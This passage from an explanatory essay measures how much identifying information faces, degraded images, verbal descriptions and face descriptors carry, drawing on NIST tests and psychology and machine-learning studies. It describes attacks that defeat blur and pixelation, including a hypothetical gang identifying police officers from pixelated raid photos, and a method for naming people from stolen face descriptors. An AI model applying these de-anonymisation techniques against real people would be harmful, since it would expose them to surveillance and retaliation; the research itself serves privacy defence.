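In *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity* (2023), Daugman argues that faces do not contain enough randomness to check a whole nation for duplicates. Eyes, nose and mouth have to be in roughly the same places to work, and the left half of a face largely repeats the right. He compares the task to the birthday problem. A group of 38 people contains 703 pairs, so if a system falsely matches one pair of strangers in 1,000, at least one false match in the group is more likely than not. In general, a false match becomes more likely than not at about √(1.386/f) people, where f is the false match rate.

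Daugman's benchmark of one false match in 1,000 is for photos of very mixed quality, and good photos allow a much stricter setting. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports on tests by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The algorithm ranked 112th on border photos missed only 1.1% of genuine pairs when set to allow one false match in a million. At that rate, Daugman's formula still gives only 1,177 people, about as many as in a large school.

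Daugman estimates the entropy of an iris at about 245 bits. Software converts the iris's texture into a code of 2,048 zeros and ones, but many of these depend on their neighbours, so the code is about as random as 245 coin tosses. Codes from two different eyes differ in about half their digits, and the chance that they differ in fewer than 30% is below one in a billion.

Even so, the system could not tell 2²⁴⁵ people apart, because two pictures of the same eye never give identical codes and it has to tolerate some disagreement. With one eye per person and a tolerance of 28%, a false match becomes likely at around 370,000 people. Using both eyes, with a tolerance of 29% for each, raises that number to about 12 billion, more than the world's population.

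Identifying one unknown man is much easier than finding every duplicate, because the system compares his photo with each stored face once instead of comparing all the stored faces with one another. In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), the best algorithms searched police photos of 12 million people and failed to rank the right person first only about 0.1% of the time. Choosing one person from 12 million takes 23.5 bits, so a good frontal photo must contain at least roughly that much information for almost everyone. FaceNet's 15-bit limit therefore applies only to that network on difficult photos.

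If the person may not be in the gallery, the system has to be able to reject everyone in it, as well as rank the right person first when he is there. According to ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, at a false positive rate of 0.001, meaning that one in 1,000 searches for an absent person produces a false match. To keep to that rate with a million people in the gallery, the system can falsely match a stranger in only about one in a billion comparisons, which corresponds to 30 bits.

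The systems have improved since. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced in August that it had come first in NIST's search of 12 million police photos. It also said that its errors in matching visa photos to border photos had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry, but it gave no error rates. In September, Singal (2026) reported in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* that TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, had climbed the rankings of the same test.

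These results apply to people who posed for a photograph taken by an official. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports an error rate of about one in 1,000 in such controlled settings, and much lower accuracy on surveillance images. Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that differences between demographic groups also persist. About 1% of people have an identical twin, and Daugman notes that face recognition algorithms in NIST's tests failed completely to tell identical twins apart.

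### Traits on the same scale

The accuracy of a trait guess also converts into bits. If the predicted and the true scores both follow bell curves and have a correlation of r, the prediction carries

−½ log₂(1 − r²)

bits about the trait. With the correlations from the face studies, this gives:

| What an attacker wants | Bits |
|---|---|
| One person among 8.3 billion | 33 |
| One person among 340 million | 28 |
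| Certainty about which of two equally large parties someone supports | 1 |
| A guess at politics from a dating-site photo (r = 0.38) | 0.11 |
| A guess at personality from a face (average r = 0.24) | 0.04 |
| A guess at politics from a studio photo, beyond age, gender and ethnicity (r = 0.22) | 0.04 |

The figure for dating-site photos is an approximation, because users there were either liberal or conservative rather than scored along a bell curve. A separate calculation gives a similar result. A label that is right for 66% of people in two equal groups carries 0.075 bits, and the score behind the label should carry somewhat more, because it also shows which guesses are most likely to be right.

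Identifying one person in a country of 340 million takes about 28 bits, which is about 250 times as much information as guessing their politics as well as Kosinski's regression did. This ratio overstates the difference, because the guess is often wrong while the identification is certain. But even knowing for certain which of two parties someone supports would take only 1 bit.

A record can therefore lose nearly all of its identifying information and still contain everything a face is known to reveal about politics. If compression leaves 3 bits, the anonymity set in that country contains more than 40 million people, but those 3 bits could include the 0.11 bits about politics. Whether they do depends on which details survive. Among Kosinski's studio volunteers, demographics alone carried 0.04 bits about politics, nearly all of it from gender. Reducing a record to the word "woman" would have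 kept most of that information and left about 170 million candidates. A passport number identifies one person, but its digits carry no information about how she votes.

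## How far a face image can be degraded and still be recognised

A newspaper may try to hide a man's identity by blurring his face, breaking it into coloured blocks or covering it with a black box. Each method leaves a different amount of information about who he is. Long before software could recognise faces, psychologists began measuring how little information people need to do so.

### Block portraits and thumbnails

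*The Recognition of Faces* (Harmon, 1973) describes experiments with "block portraits". A computer divided a photograph into a grid of 16 by 16 squares and gave each square its average brightness, rounded to one of 8 or 16 greys. Harmon showed 14 of these portraits to 28 people, along with a list of 28 names that included the right ones. They named 48% correctly, against about 4% for guessing. Some faces were much easier to recognise than others, mostly because of where the grid fell, since a square might frame an eye or cut it in half. With the best grid position for each face, accuracy rose to 95%.

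Each square is one of eight greys, which takes 3 bits to store, so the whole grid holds 768 bits. The face covered 108 squares on average, or 324 bits. Picking one name out of 28 takes less than 5 bits, so the participants needed only a small fraction of the bits the picture could hold.

Squinting at a block portrait blurs it further but makes the face easier to recognise. Harmon and his colleague Bela Julesz found that the grid of blocks adds patterns that are not in the photograph, and that the patterns closest in scale to the remaining facial detail hide it most. Blurring removes some of these patterns.

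Harmon also tested smooth blur on portraits of 256 by 256 points, replacing each point with the average of a square window around it. With a window 27 points wide, people who knew all 28 candidates named 84% of the portraits correctly. With a window of 51 points, a fifth of the picture's width, the eyes and mouth had disappeared, but accuracy was still almost 60%. The remaining head shape, hairline and shoulders were enough to tell a few acquaintances apart. One man was easy to recognise at any level of blur because of his round, bald head.

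*Face Recognition by Humans* (Sinha, Balas and colleagues, 2006) reports that participants in a study by Yip and Sinha recognised more than half of a set of familiar faces blurred to the equivalent of 7 by 10 pixels, the size of Walter Dunn's thumbnail. They had no list of names to choose from, which would have made the task easier. Accuracy stopped improving at about 19 by 27 pixels. Someone who knows 4,000 faces needs about 12 bits to pick out one of them, or fewer if the person is as famous as Elvis Presley, whose face was in the study.

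Fine detail alone is less useful. In another experiment that Sinha and his colleagues describe, people recognised 90% of a set of photographs but only 47% of drawings that kept just the contours. Eyebrows are large and dark enough to survive a good deal of blur, and erasing them from photographs of celebrities hurt recognition more than erasing the eyes.

### Blends of several faces

Blending several faces dilutes each person's features but keeps the picture sharp, unlike blurring, which removes fine detail but keeps a person's coarse features. In *How Much Face Identity Information Is Required for Face Recognition?*, Zhao and Bülthoff (2025) scanned 20 colleagues' faces in three dimensions, without their hair, and averaged them in groups. They showed blends of three faces to 31 people who knew the colleagues and asked them to pick the three names from a list of all 20. The participants averaged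 1.5 correct names, compared with the 0.45 expected from guessing.

To find the limit, the researchers showed a single face next to a blend and asked whether it was part of the blend. Thirty colleagues did better than chance with blends of up to eight faces, where each face contributes 12.5%, but not with blends of ten. They could see the candidate face and only had to answer yes or no, although a news release from the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, *How Little Information Do We Need to Recognize a Face?* (2025), describes the eight-face result as identification. With eight faces, they said yes to 37% of the faces that were in the blend and 23% of those that were not. If half the candidates are in the blend, 57% of the answers are correct, and each answer gives only about 0.02 bits of information about whether the face is there.

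The limit at ten faces is also uncertain. The participants said yes to 28% of the faces that were in those blends and 21% of the faces that were not, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, but each participant had answered only 16 questions about blends of that size. The researchers then used a different set of faces to test 24 people who knew none of them, with 80 questions for each blend size. This group did better than chance at ten and sixteen faces but not at twelve. The odd result at sixteen probably arose because those blends happened to look more like the faces in them than like the other faces.

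In another experiment, the limit was much higher. Lidborg, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *How much identity information is necessary for familiar face recognition?*, blended pairs of celebrities and recorded the brain's electrical response to a clear photograph shown immediately afterwards. The response changed if the blend had contained at least 60% of the photographed celebrity, but not if it had contained 40% or less. They conclude that the dominant face suppresses the other. An equal blend of eight faces has no dominant face, and averaging many faces also smooths out distinctive features that could hide a faint resemblance.

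The tasks also differ, since recognising a celebrity unprompted is harder than judging whether a blend resembles a face on the same screen. A detective comparing an image with a suspect's photograph has the easier task.

### Why familiarity helps

Zhao and Bülthoff repeated the test with blends of three faces, this time showing all 20 candidates around each blend. Seven people who knew the candidates found 2.3 of the three faces on average, while 26 who did not found 1.8. The gap can be much wider with poor photographs and video. Sinha and colleagues report that people are bad at matching two different photographs of a stranger, but much better at recognising colleagues they know well in low-quality surveillance video. Police officers with long forensic experience also do poorly unless they know the person.

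One explanation, which *Identity in the spotlight* describes, is that people who know a face have seen it in many lights, moods and angles, and have learned what stays the same. Menon, Kemp and White (2018), in *More than a sum of parts*, tested this idea on 113 people. Some watched one video clip of a person, some watched two clips of the same person under one name, and others watched two under different names, as if they showed different people. Matching was better after two clips than after one, and better still when both clips had the same name. Both two-clip groups saw the same number of clips, so the extra improvement must have come from combining them into one person's range of appearances.

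A friend of Dunn's knows how his face varies from one picture to the next, so they can discount a shadow in the thumbnail that a stranger might mistake for a hollow cheek. A blur that stops most readers of a national newspaper from recognising a woman may therefore not stop her colleagues, who may be the people she most needs to hide from.

### Recognition software and small faces

Balazia and colleagues measured how well a face recognition network still separated people after the photographs in four collections were reduced from 224 to 36 pixels a side and enlarged again. They call the effect surprisingly low. In the largest collection, the uniqueness score fell by 1.4%, from 0.5420 to 0.5345. However, they calculate the score by squeezing a relative entropy into a narrow range, which makes changes look small. Undoing that step gives a loss of 18% for the same collection, and between 5%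 and 29% across all four. Even at 36 by 36, the photographs have about 18 times as many pixels as Yip and Sinha's coarsest pictures.

In *Low Quality Images are Less Informative*, Adler and Youmaran blurred photographs step by step and recalculated the biometric information, in bits, each time. The information at first fell almost in proportion to the blur, then levelled off. This is consistent with Harmon's finding that people could still recognise many faces after the features had disappeared. But the photographs showed only 16 people, the same people used for the earlier estimate of 45 bits, so the shape of the curve is more trustworthy than the number of bits.

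Faces that are small because the camera was far away are harder to recognise than shrunken studio photographs, because they also suffer from noise, motion and poor light. The usual test is TinyFace, a collection of 169,403 faces from crowded scenes, which average 20 by 16 pixels according to *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025). *FaceMoE* (Narayan and Patel, 2026) describes a network developed for such pictures that ranked the right person first 76% of the time. *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of images to be searched at about 157,000. Picking out one of them takes about 17 bits of information, or somewhat fewer if the target appears more than once.

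Faces in surveillance video are even harder to recognise. On footage from a collection covering 202 people, Narayan and Patel's network ranked the right person first 45% of the time. When it also had to reject people who were not in the gallery of known faces, with false alarms in only 1% of those searches, it found just 15% of the people who were in the gallery.

Luevano and colleagues found that, of the training methods they compared, the one that worked best on shrunken photographs did worst on TinyFace, so tests on shrunken photographs can mislead. When they shrank faces to 14 or 7 pixels, their small networks missed more than 90% of same-person pairs at a fixed threshold. This does not prove that people recognise faces better than software, because Yip and Sinha's participants named people they knew, whereas the networks compared strangers.

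Software can acquire something like familiarity, however. McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016), in *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, took clear photographs of known people, obscured them in the same way as the pictures they wanted to identify, and trained a network to name the people in them. The network never had to restore a face. On photographs of 530 celebrities broken into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, its first guess was right 57% of the time, against 0.19% by chance. (Harmon's "16 by 16" was the number of blocks, not the size of each one.)

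With only 40 people to choose from, the network correctly identified 57% of faces blurred with YouTube's tool and over 95% of pixelated faces at every block size tested. The photographs were originally 92 by 112 pixels, so at that size the largest blocks would reduce each one to a grid of about 6 by 7 blocks.

These results are old, and newer networks would probably do better. But the method works only if the attacker has a list of candidates and photographs of all of them. McPherson and colleagues reproduce a newspaper picture of British police raiding a drug gang, with the officers' faces hidden in blocks of about 12 by 12 pixels. A gang that had collected photographs of the local officers could try to find out which of them took part in the raid.

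### Why file size does not measure anonymity

A grey thumbnail of 7 by 10 pixels, at 8 bits per pixel, holds 560 bits, which is 17 times the 33 bits needed to single out one person on Earth. But 560 bits is only an upper limit on the identifying information, and the thumbnail may not identify anybody. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, most arrangements of 70 pixels look nothing like a face, and many of the differences between real pictures come from lighting and angle. A limit this high does not help someone decide whether a picture is safe to publish.

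The limit is useful only for extremely small pictures. *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes cameras that record a whole scene at a resolution such as 16 by 12 pixels, so that a face takes up 2 by 2 pixels or less. Four grey pixels hold 32 bits, which is just short of the 33 needed to single out one person among everyone alive, even if every bit helped to tell people apart, which is impossible. But singling out one employee among 500 takes only 9 bits, so the arithmetic alone doesn't show that such a camera hides people in an office.

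Two files of the same size can also differ greatly in how much of a face they preserve. In *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, Hurtik and Sochor (2026) tried to fit a face image into a barcode on an identity document. They compressed studio portraits to 512 bytes and set the recognition software to allow one false match in 10,000. The software failed to match between 28% and 98% of pairs of images of the same person after compression with JPEG or three newer formats, but only 1.8% after compression with a method that their company, Innovatrics, had trained to preserve identity.

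### Blur, blocks and black boxes

*Privacy Blur*, a 2025 paper by Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues at Meta, compares four ways of hiding part of a picture. "Cropping" here means covering the area with black. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, in which nearer pixels count for more. Pixelation divides the area into blocks and gives each block its average colour. The fourth method pixelates the area and adds random noise to the colours of the blocks.

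Pixelation discards information that blur only spreads out. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have brightness 200 and 40. A simple blur might replace each with three quarters of its own value plus one quarter of the other's, giving 160 and 80. This keeps the sum at 240 and halves the difference, so anyone who knows the rule can double the difference back to 160 and recover 200 and 40. Pixelation replaces both values with their average, 120. The originals can't be recovered from that, because they could have been 200 and 40, 130 and 110, or any other pair that adds up to 240.

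In practice, software rounds the blurred values, which loses a little information. The more a blur shrinks the differences between pixels, the more reversing it magnifies the rounding error. Strong blur is therefore harder to undo than weak blur, though Meta's researchers could still partly undo it.

They tested two kinds of attack. In a reversal attack, the attacker tries to reconstruct the hidden content by searching for an image that would produce the published picture when obscured in the same way. This requires knowing the method and its settings, which some publishers release with their data. In a discrimination attack, the attacker trains a classifier on similarly obscured examples with known answers, then uses it to choose among a limited number of possibilities. McPherson's attack on celebrity photographs was a discrimination attack. Discrimination reveals less than reversal, but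 it can work on a picture that nobody could reconstruct, because choosing among a few possibilities takes little information (only 3.3 bits to tell ten digits apart).

To avoid violating anyone's privacy, Mahloujifar and colleagues measured success on house numbers, handwritten digits and licence plates instead of faces. The table shows how many digits or characters the software read correctly:

| Method | House numbers, reversal | Licence plates, reversal | House numbers, discrimination | Handwritten digits, discrimination |
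|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker blur | 84% | 88% | 84% | 98% |
| Stronger blur | 55% | 60% | 72% | 96% |
| Pixelation, 4 by 4 blocks | 26% | 25% | 55% | 84% |
| The same with noise | 26% | 25% | 49% | 81% |
| Pixelation, 2 by 2 blocks | 20% | 23% | 24% | 51% |
| Pixelation, a single block | 20% | 22% | 20% | 22% |

Reversal worked well against blur. Before the attack, the software could read only 35% of the characters on the weakly blurred plates. Reversal made almost no difference against pixelation. The software read about a fifth of the house numbers even when a single colour had replaced the whole digit, probably because some digits are more common than others. For handwritten digits, a single grey level may also carry a little information, since an 8 takes more ink than a 1, but covering the area with black removes it.

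Discrimination succeeded against 4 by 4 blocks, especially on the clean handwritten digits. Adding noise made little difference, perhaps because the researchers added so little.

The percentages do not carry over directly to faces, because there are only ten digits, while a stranger's face could belong to any of millions of people and is much harder to identify. But when the attacker has a short list of candidates, as McPherson's team did, faces can be as easy to identify as digits. Pixelation protects a face best when it leaves very few blocks and the attacker has many candidates.

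People who publish pictures for training AI models have little reason to blur faces rather than replace them with a solid colour. When Meta's researchers trained an image classifier on photographs with every face replaced by its average colour, its accuracy fell from 75.9% to 75.4%. With blurred faces, it fell to 75.0%. How faces are hidden matters slightly more for software that estimates body poses, which performed worst when the faces were blacked out.

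### Why sharpening cannot restore a lost face

Once pixelation has replaced pixel values of 200 and 40 with their average, 120, a sharpening program can only estimate the originals. It may produce a plausible face, because it has learned from many photographs which pixel combinations are common in faces. This adds no information about whose face was in the picture, so the result may not match any real person.

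The best-known example is PULSE, a program that researchers at Duke University presented in 2020. It turns a face of 16 by 16 pixels into one of 1,024 by 1,024, replacing each pixel with 4,096 new ones. It searches the output of a face generator for a sharp face that matches the small picture when shrunk. When a user gave it a small picture of Barack Obama, it returned the face of a white man, probably because the generator had learned from more white faces than black ones. The result still met the program's criterion, because it shrank to nearly the same pixels as Obama's picture. The researchers had said that PULSE produces faces of people who do not exist and that it cannot be used to identify anyone.

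Sharpening can also hinder recognition software. Luevano and colleagues found that a network correctly identified 71% of TinyFace pictures when they only enlarged them, but 52% when they sharpened them first, even though they had trained the sharpening step to preserve identity. Further training raised the figure to 64%. Narayan and Patel mention earlier research suggesting that sharpening can produce a face with a made-up identity.

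Squinting at a block portrait and reversing a blur both work because the information is still in the picture. Squinting makes it easier to see, and reversing the blur moves it back to where it was.

### A black box above a numbered shirt

Covering a face with a black box removes everything the face could reveal, which often makes the person much harder to recognise. In the surveillance video that Sinha and colleagues describe, people who knew the person on screen recognised them almost as well when the researchers hid the body, but much less well when they hid the face. An ordinary body in ordinary clothes gives an observer few clues to who someone is.

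Mahloujifar and colleagues mention a case that their tests leave out, a footballer in uniform whose face is covered. His shirt still shows the team's colours and his number. If the colours identify the club and it has 25 players, the number provides the remaining 4.6 bits needed to identify him. Clubs reassign numbers, so an observer also needs to know the season, which an advertisement at the edge of the pitch might reveal. The observer can then look up the player's name in an old match programme. To hide his identity, the publisher would also have to cover the number and perhaps the name on the back of his shirt.

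## How much of a face survives in a verbal description

A written description is also a lossy compression of a face. To test how well a face could be restored from a description, Harmon had an experienced artist describe faces in photographs and a second artist draw them from the text. The first drawings resembled the originals but got important features and proportions wrong. The first artist then gave simple corrections, such as "The hair should be bushier at the temples", and the likeness quickly improved. This feedback is efficient because the describer only has to mention the remaining errors.

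In Harmon's test, colleagues who often saw the people at work recognised almost half of the sketches drawn from descriptions and about 93% of those the second artist drew directly from the photographs. Most of the loss therefore came from the description, not the drawing, even though much of the text referred to a catalogue of pictures showing head shapes, eye spacings and lip thicknesses. Harmon notes that few untrained witnesses can describe a face usefully in words, though most can point to similar features.

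### Identifying strangers from words alone

*Let's talk about faces* (Tyler, Towler and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people can match faces through conversation, without a catalogue or a drawing. Students in 51 pairs sat with a screen between them. Each student saw one studio photograph of a face, and the pair had to decide, only by talking, whether their two photographs showed the same person. They were right 72.5% of the time. When the same students worked alone with both photographs side by side, they averaged 81.3%. Earlier research found that working in pairs can improve face matching, so relying on words may reduce accuracy by more than the roughly nine-point difference between these scores.

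The loss in accuracy came entirely from photographs of different people. When the photographs showed the same person, the pairs who talked were right 87% of the time, about as often as students who saw both photographs. When they showed different people, the pairs noticed only 58% of the time, compared with 77% for students who saw both. Tyler and colleagues suggest that a student who hears about thick eyebrows may look at the face on their own screen and agree that the description fits. A police officer who made the same errors with a description heard over the radio would wrongly stop 42 of every 100 people he checked who were not the suspect.

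In an experiment reported in *Eyewitness descriptions without memory* (Kramer and Gous, 2020), one person described a face while looking at it, and a partner tried to find it among ten photographs. The partner was right 73% of the time when the line-up contained the same photograph, but only 22% of the time when it contained a different photograph of the same person. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

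Tyler and colleagues had more success with written descriptions. They asked 36 people to describe ten young white men, and 410 others to use the descriptions to pick each man from four similar faces. The readers were right 62% of the time, even though the writers had seen different photographs of the men. But the readers had fewer faces to choose from than Kramer and Gous's participants, and the two photographs of each man were taken only minutes apart. One description mentions hair styled to stick up and a tuft of hair under the lip, which would help a reader identify the man in a photograph taken the same day but perhaps not in one taken a month later.

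The table converts these results into bits. For the line-ups, it assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the other faces.

| Task | Right by guessing | Right | Bits per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person or not, by talking | 50% | 72.5% | 0.17 |
| Same person or not, seeing both photographs | 50% | 81.3% | 0.31 |
| One face of four, different photograph from the same session | 25% | 62% | 0.44 |
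| One face of ten, same photograph | 10% | 73% | 1.6 |
| One face of ten, different photograph | 10% | 22% | 0.09 |

Changing the photograph removed more than nine-tenths of the information in Kramer and Gous's line-ups. They found some evidence that the drop came partly from the difficulty of recognising a stranger in two different photographs, and not only from the limits of verbal description.

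### Descriptions, composites and synthetic faces

Police often turn a witness's memory into a picture called a facial composite. With current software, the witness picks the best likenesses from a set of artificial faces and the program blends them into a new set, repeating this until one face looks right. *Evaluating the utility of facial identification information* (Scott, Tredoux and Nortje, 2023) compared composites with plain descriptions. Sixteen South African students spent ten minutes with a man who posed as a tarot-card reader. They later described him and made a composite of him from memory, then did the same for a second man while looking at him. The researchers also used software to generate a face from each student's ratings of 41 facial features of the kind a police checklist might include.

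They then gave this material to 167 people who knew neither man. Each person saw 24 similar faces, crossed out those that did not fit, and ranked all 24 by how well they fitted:

| Material | Average rank of the right man (1 is best) | Faces left after crossing out |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 8.3 | 9.3 |
| Composite | 12.6 | 7.4 |
| Synthetic face | 14.0 | 7.3 |

Random ranking would put the right man at position 12.5 on average, so the composites did not help these viewers, and the synthetic faces did slightly worse than chance. Both still led people to cross out more faces than the descriptions did. An investigator who judged the evidence by how many faces it eliminated would therefore have preferred the composites and synthetic faces, even though the descriptions were better evidence.

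Scott and colleagues explain that a composite has to show every feature, even those the witness is unsure about, while a description can leave those out. Viewers may also treat a picture as an exact likeness and reject anyone who differs from it.

The study had only two targets, and the pictures of one did particularly badly, so another pair of men might give different ranks. It also didn't test the main purpose of composites, which is to help someone who already knows the offender recognize him. Scott and colleagues cite naming rates below 50% in realistic laboratory tests and about 60% in police figures based on arrests. The test was unusually hard for the descriptions, though, because the researchers had chosen the other 23 faces to fit a typical description of the man.

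### Where the detail goes

English has few everyday words for the shape of a face, and each covers a wide range of shapes. *RGFVR* (2026), a paper on restoring face videos, points out that "brown eyes" gives neither the exact shade nor the texture. The problem is worse for noses and jaws. In the AI-written comparisons of faces printed in *VerLM* (2026), "almond-shaped" eyes and "straight nose" recur so often that they rule out hardly anyone.

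People also apply the same words differently. Kramer and Gous found only moderate agreement between different people's descriptions of the same face. In *Text-Guided Face Recognition using Multi-Granularity Cross-Modal Contrastive Learning*, Hasan, Sami and Nasrabadi (2023) write that annotators can disagree about whether someone's nose is sharp, and that one annotator may ignore a feature another considers important. Models can disagree too. In one *VerLM* example, one model described both faces in a pair as heart-shaped, while another described one as round and the other as heart-shaped.

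Some details in a description reflect the photograph rather than the person. A describer who has seen only one picture cannot easily tell whether a man always has heavy eyelids or was tired that day. *DiFace* (Sun and Zheng, 2023) criticizes the usual captioned face datasets for mixing lasting features, such as the nose, with expressions, accessories and make-up. A caption that mentions a smile and an earring may match its own photograph very well and still mislead someone looking for the person.

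### Why a longer description may not help

Some of the writers in Tyler and colleagues' written test were super-recognisers, people who score exceptionally well on face recognition tests. Readers identified 65% of the men from the super-recognisers' descriptions, whether these were shorter or longer than 50 words. They identified 58% from the other writers' short descriptions and 62% from their long ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

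The quality of the description mattered much more. The researchers gave new readers the three most and three least successful descriptions of each man, and the readers were right 91% of the time with the best and 43% with the worst. Yet the researchers found no obvious difference between the features that better and worse writers mentioned. In the conversations, neither the number of features a pair discussed nor comments about personality or resemblance to a celebrity predicted the pair's accuracy.

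Extra detail in a description can make a reader more likely to reject the right person. Suppose each detail fits a quarter of strangers, and a reader looking at another photograph of the man described agrees with each detail 80% of the time. The reader starts with 10,000 candidates and rejects anyone who doesn't fit every detail. Two details leave about 625 strangers and a 64% chance that the right man remains. Five details leave about 10 strangers, but the chance that he remains falls to 33%. A reader who counted how many details fitted, instead of rejecting people at the first mismatch, would reject him less often.

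Scott and colleagues report that witnesses' descriptions of eyes, noses and mouths are typically less than 40% accurate. Their descriptions as a whole are more than 80% accurate, mainly because they stick to basics such as sex, age and build. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes research in which people gave less complete but more accurate descriptions two days after seeing a face than they did within hours. The researchers suggest that the delay may have given participants time to work out which features were most striking.

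### Early software for matching words to faces

In 2023, Hasan and colleagues combined captions with poor photographs to recognize faces. With the system set to accept one false match in 100,000, a standard recognition network accepted 60% of genuine pairs among ordinary pictures from a celebrity collection, and adding captions raised this to 68%. On the worst pictures, captions raised the figure from 12% to 24%. Captions seem to help most when the image is most degraded, though some of the gain may have come from the combined system's extra training. The published comparisons do not include the same system with meaningless captions, which would have helped to check this.

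Sun and Zheng's system, from the same year, matched faces to words alone, using descriptions drawn from yes/no labels, such as "male, no beard, oval face". It correctly classified whether a description and a photograph belonged together almost 80% of the time. In a gallery of 300 faces, it ranked the right one in its top 30 in 63% of searches, compared with 10% by chance. This test resembles Kramer and Gous's easier line-up, because the labels described the same photographs that were in the gallery.

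No software could have identified people from these descriptions with 100% accuracy, because different people can share the same description. One woman's entire description was "female, no beard", which fits many people in a gallery of 300 celebrities.

### Reading, drawing and naming from a descriptor

Unlike a caption, a face descriptor distinguishes people well but means nothing to a human reader. In *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) found an efficient way to translate descriptors into words using image-text models such as CLIP. These models turn pictures and sentences into lists of numbers, and are trained to give a picture and its caption similar lists. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026) explains that such a model represents a face partly through the words that appeared with it online, and inherits any bias in those words.

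Rubab and colleagues ran the same photographs through a face recognition network and an image-text model. This gave them pairs of lists, a for the face descriptor and c for the other model's numbers. They then looked for the table of weights W that minimises

Σ ‖(a − μₐ)W − (c − μ_c)‖²

where μₐ and μ_c are the averages of the two kinds of list. Each translated number is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers in the face descriptor, plus a constant. The fit takes a few seconds on an ordinary processor and needs no names or labels. An attacker with a stolen database of descriptors would still need matching pairs to fit the weights, most easily by running the same recognition network on other photographs. All the networks in the study are public.

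After translation, anyone can search a database of descriptors by typing a sentence. The researchers tried nine demographic queries, such as "a photo of a man" and "an old person", and measured average precision, which is 1 when every face that fits the query ranks above every face that does not. Translated descriptors from the best face network scored between 0.77 and 0.81, depending on the image-text model, about the same as searching the photographs themselves (0.76 to 0.80). Untranslated descriptors scored about 0.29. Translated descriptors also did about as well as photographs on other queries, such as "a person wearing eyeglasses". The descriptors contained traces of glasses even though a person can take them off and nobody had trained the recognition networks to record them.

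The search gets worse when the attacker's photographs differ from those in the database. When weights fitted to celebrity pictures were applied to a different collection, the score for one of the better networks fell from 0.76 to 0.61, and the score for an older type fell from 0.73 to 0.37.

The researchers also fed translated descriptors into image generators. Across seven attributes, including gender, age band, beard and glasses, the resulting faces matched the originals 76% to 83% of the time, compared with about 60% for the untranslated and randomly transformed descriptors. The faces did not preserve identity. Their cosine similarity to the originals was between 0.04 and 0.16, compared with an average of about 0.5 for two real photographs of the same celebrity and 0.08 for photographs of strangers. Generators designed for faces keep more of the identity, but the one that Rubab and colleagues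 tried reached only 0.24 to 0.28.

Naming worked better, even without a database of labelled faces, because an image-text model is trained on many famous people's faces alongside their names. Rubab and colleagues used the model to turn the names of 500 celebrities into numbers, then chose the name whose numbers were closest to the translated descriptor. With the best face network, the first choice was right 63% of the time and the right name was in the top ten 92% of the time, compared with 0.2% and 2% by chance. With two older networks, the first choice was right only about 17% of the time, so how much a descriptor reveals depends heavily on the network that produced it.

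These results apply to famous people. In another collection, the method correctly named the person in 95% of photographs of people who appeared more than 50 times, but in only 12% of photographs of people who appeared once. It was also poor at detecting when a person's name was missing from the list. When the list covered only half of the people, and the researchers allowed the method to wrongly name 1% of the others, the best network correctly named 26% of the people on the list.

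Rubab and colleagues stress that the translation adds no information about the person. The 512 numbers already encoded the age, the beard and much of the identity, and the name came from what the image-text model had learned from the web.

### Captions written by AI models

Recent systems that track people across cameras also use captions, mostly about clothes. *Beyond Pedestrians* (2026) has a model describe each person's clothes, shoes, hairstyle, gender and belongings. Such a caption could help find a dancer again later in the same show, but would be much less useful the next day, when she is wearing something else.

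*NEXT* (2025) shows how unreliable these captions can be. It gives captions for images of one person taken with an ordinary camera, a near-infrared camera and a thermal camera. An existing method's caption for the ordinary image is full of the word "unknown", while its near-infrared caption describes a woman with long hair and its thermal caption describes a man with a black backpack. The paper's own method queries several models about each attribute and combines their answers according to their confidence. Its captions all describe a man, but two call him an adult and the other calls him a teenager.

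In both papers, the software uses the captions together with the pictures, so the results do not show how well the captions alone would identify anyone. A direct test would have a current model caption one photograph, then have a reader or another model use the caption to find the person among photographs from a different day. Kramer and Gous's 22% is a useful warning about descriptions by people, but until someone runs this test on a large gallery, we don't know whether it holds for models.

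### Dunn's caption and his descriptor

The caption describes Walter Dunn's face only by his approximate age, a short grey beard and a slight smile, and the smile is temporary. If one person in 16 is a man in his fifties, and one in eight of those men has such a beard, the description fits about 2.7 million people in a country of 340 million. Any further identifying detail has to come from his build, his clothes and the setting. Sixty more words about the shape of his nose would probably not help a stranger much to recognize him, and might lead them to rule him out by mistake.

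Dunn's descriptor is unreadable, but it could pick him out of millions of people if a database held another descriptor of him. With Rubab and colleagues' translation, a clerk could type "an older man with a grey beard" and find Dunn's descriptor among the results. The list of names would probably fail, because the web contains few captioned photographs of a man who sells farm supplies. If his neighbour deleted the photograph and kept only the descriptor, a search could still reveal his age and his beard.

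## Linking a photo or an anonymous profile to a name

Neither Walter Dunn's caption nor his descriptor contains his name. To find it, a searcher needs another record that matches the caption or descriptor and includes his name, such as a captioned photo on a trade association's website. If no such record exists, the search fails, however detailed the caption or descriptor is.

Matching gets harder as the number of candidates grows, because more of them will resemble Dunn. It also gets harder if he may not be among them, because the searcher can't simply pick the closest match.

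### Voter lists, film ratings and phone locations

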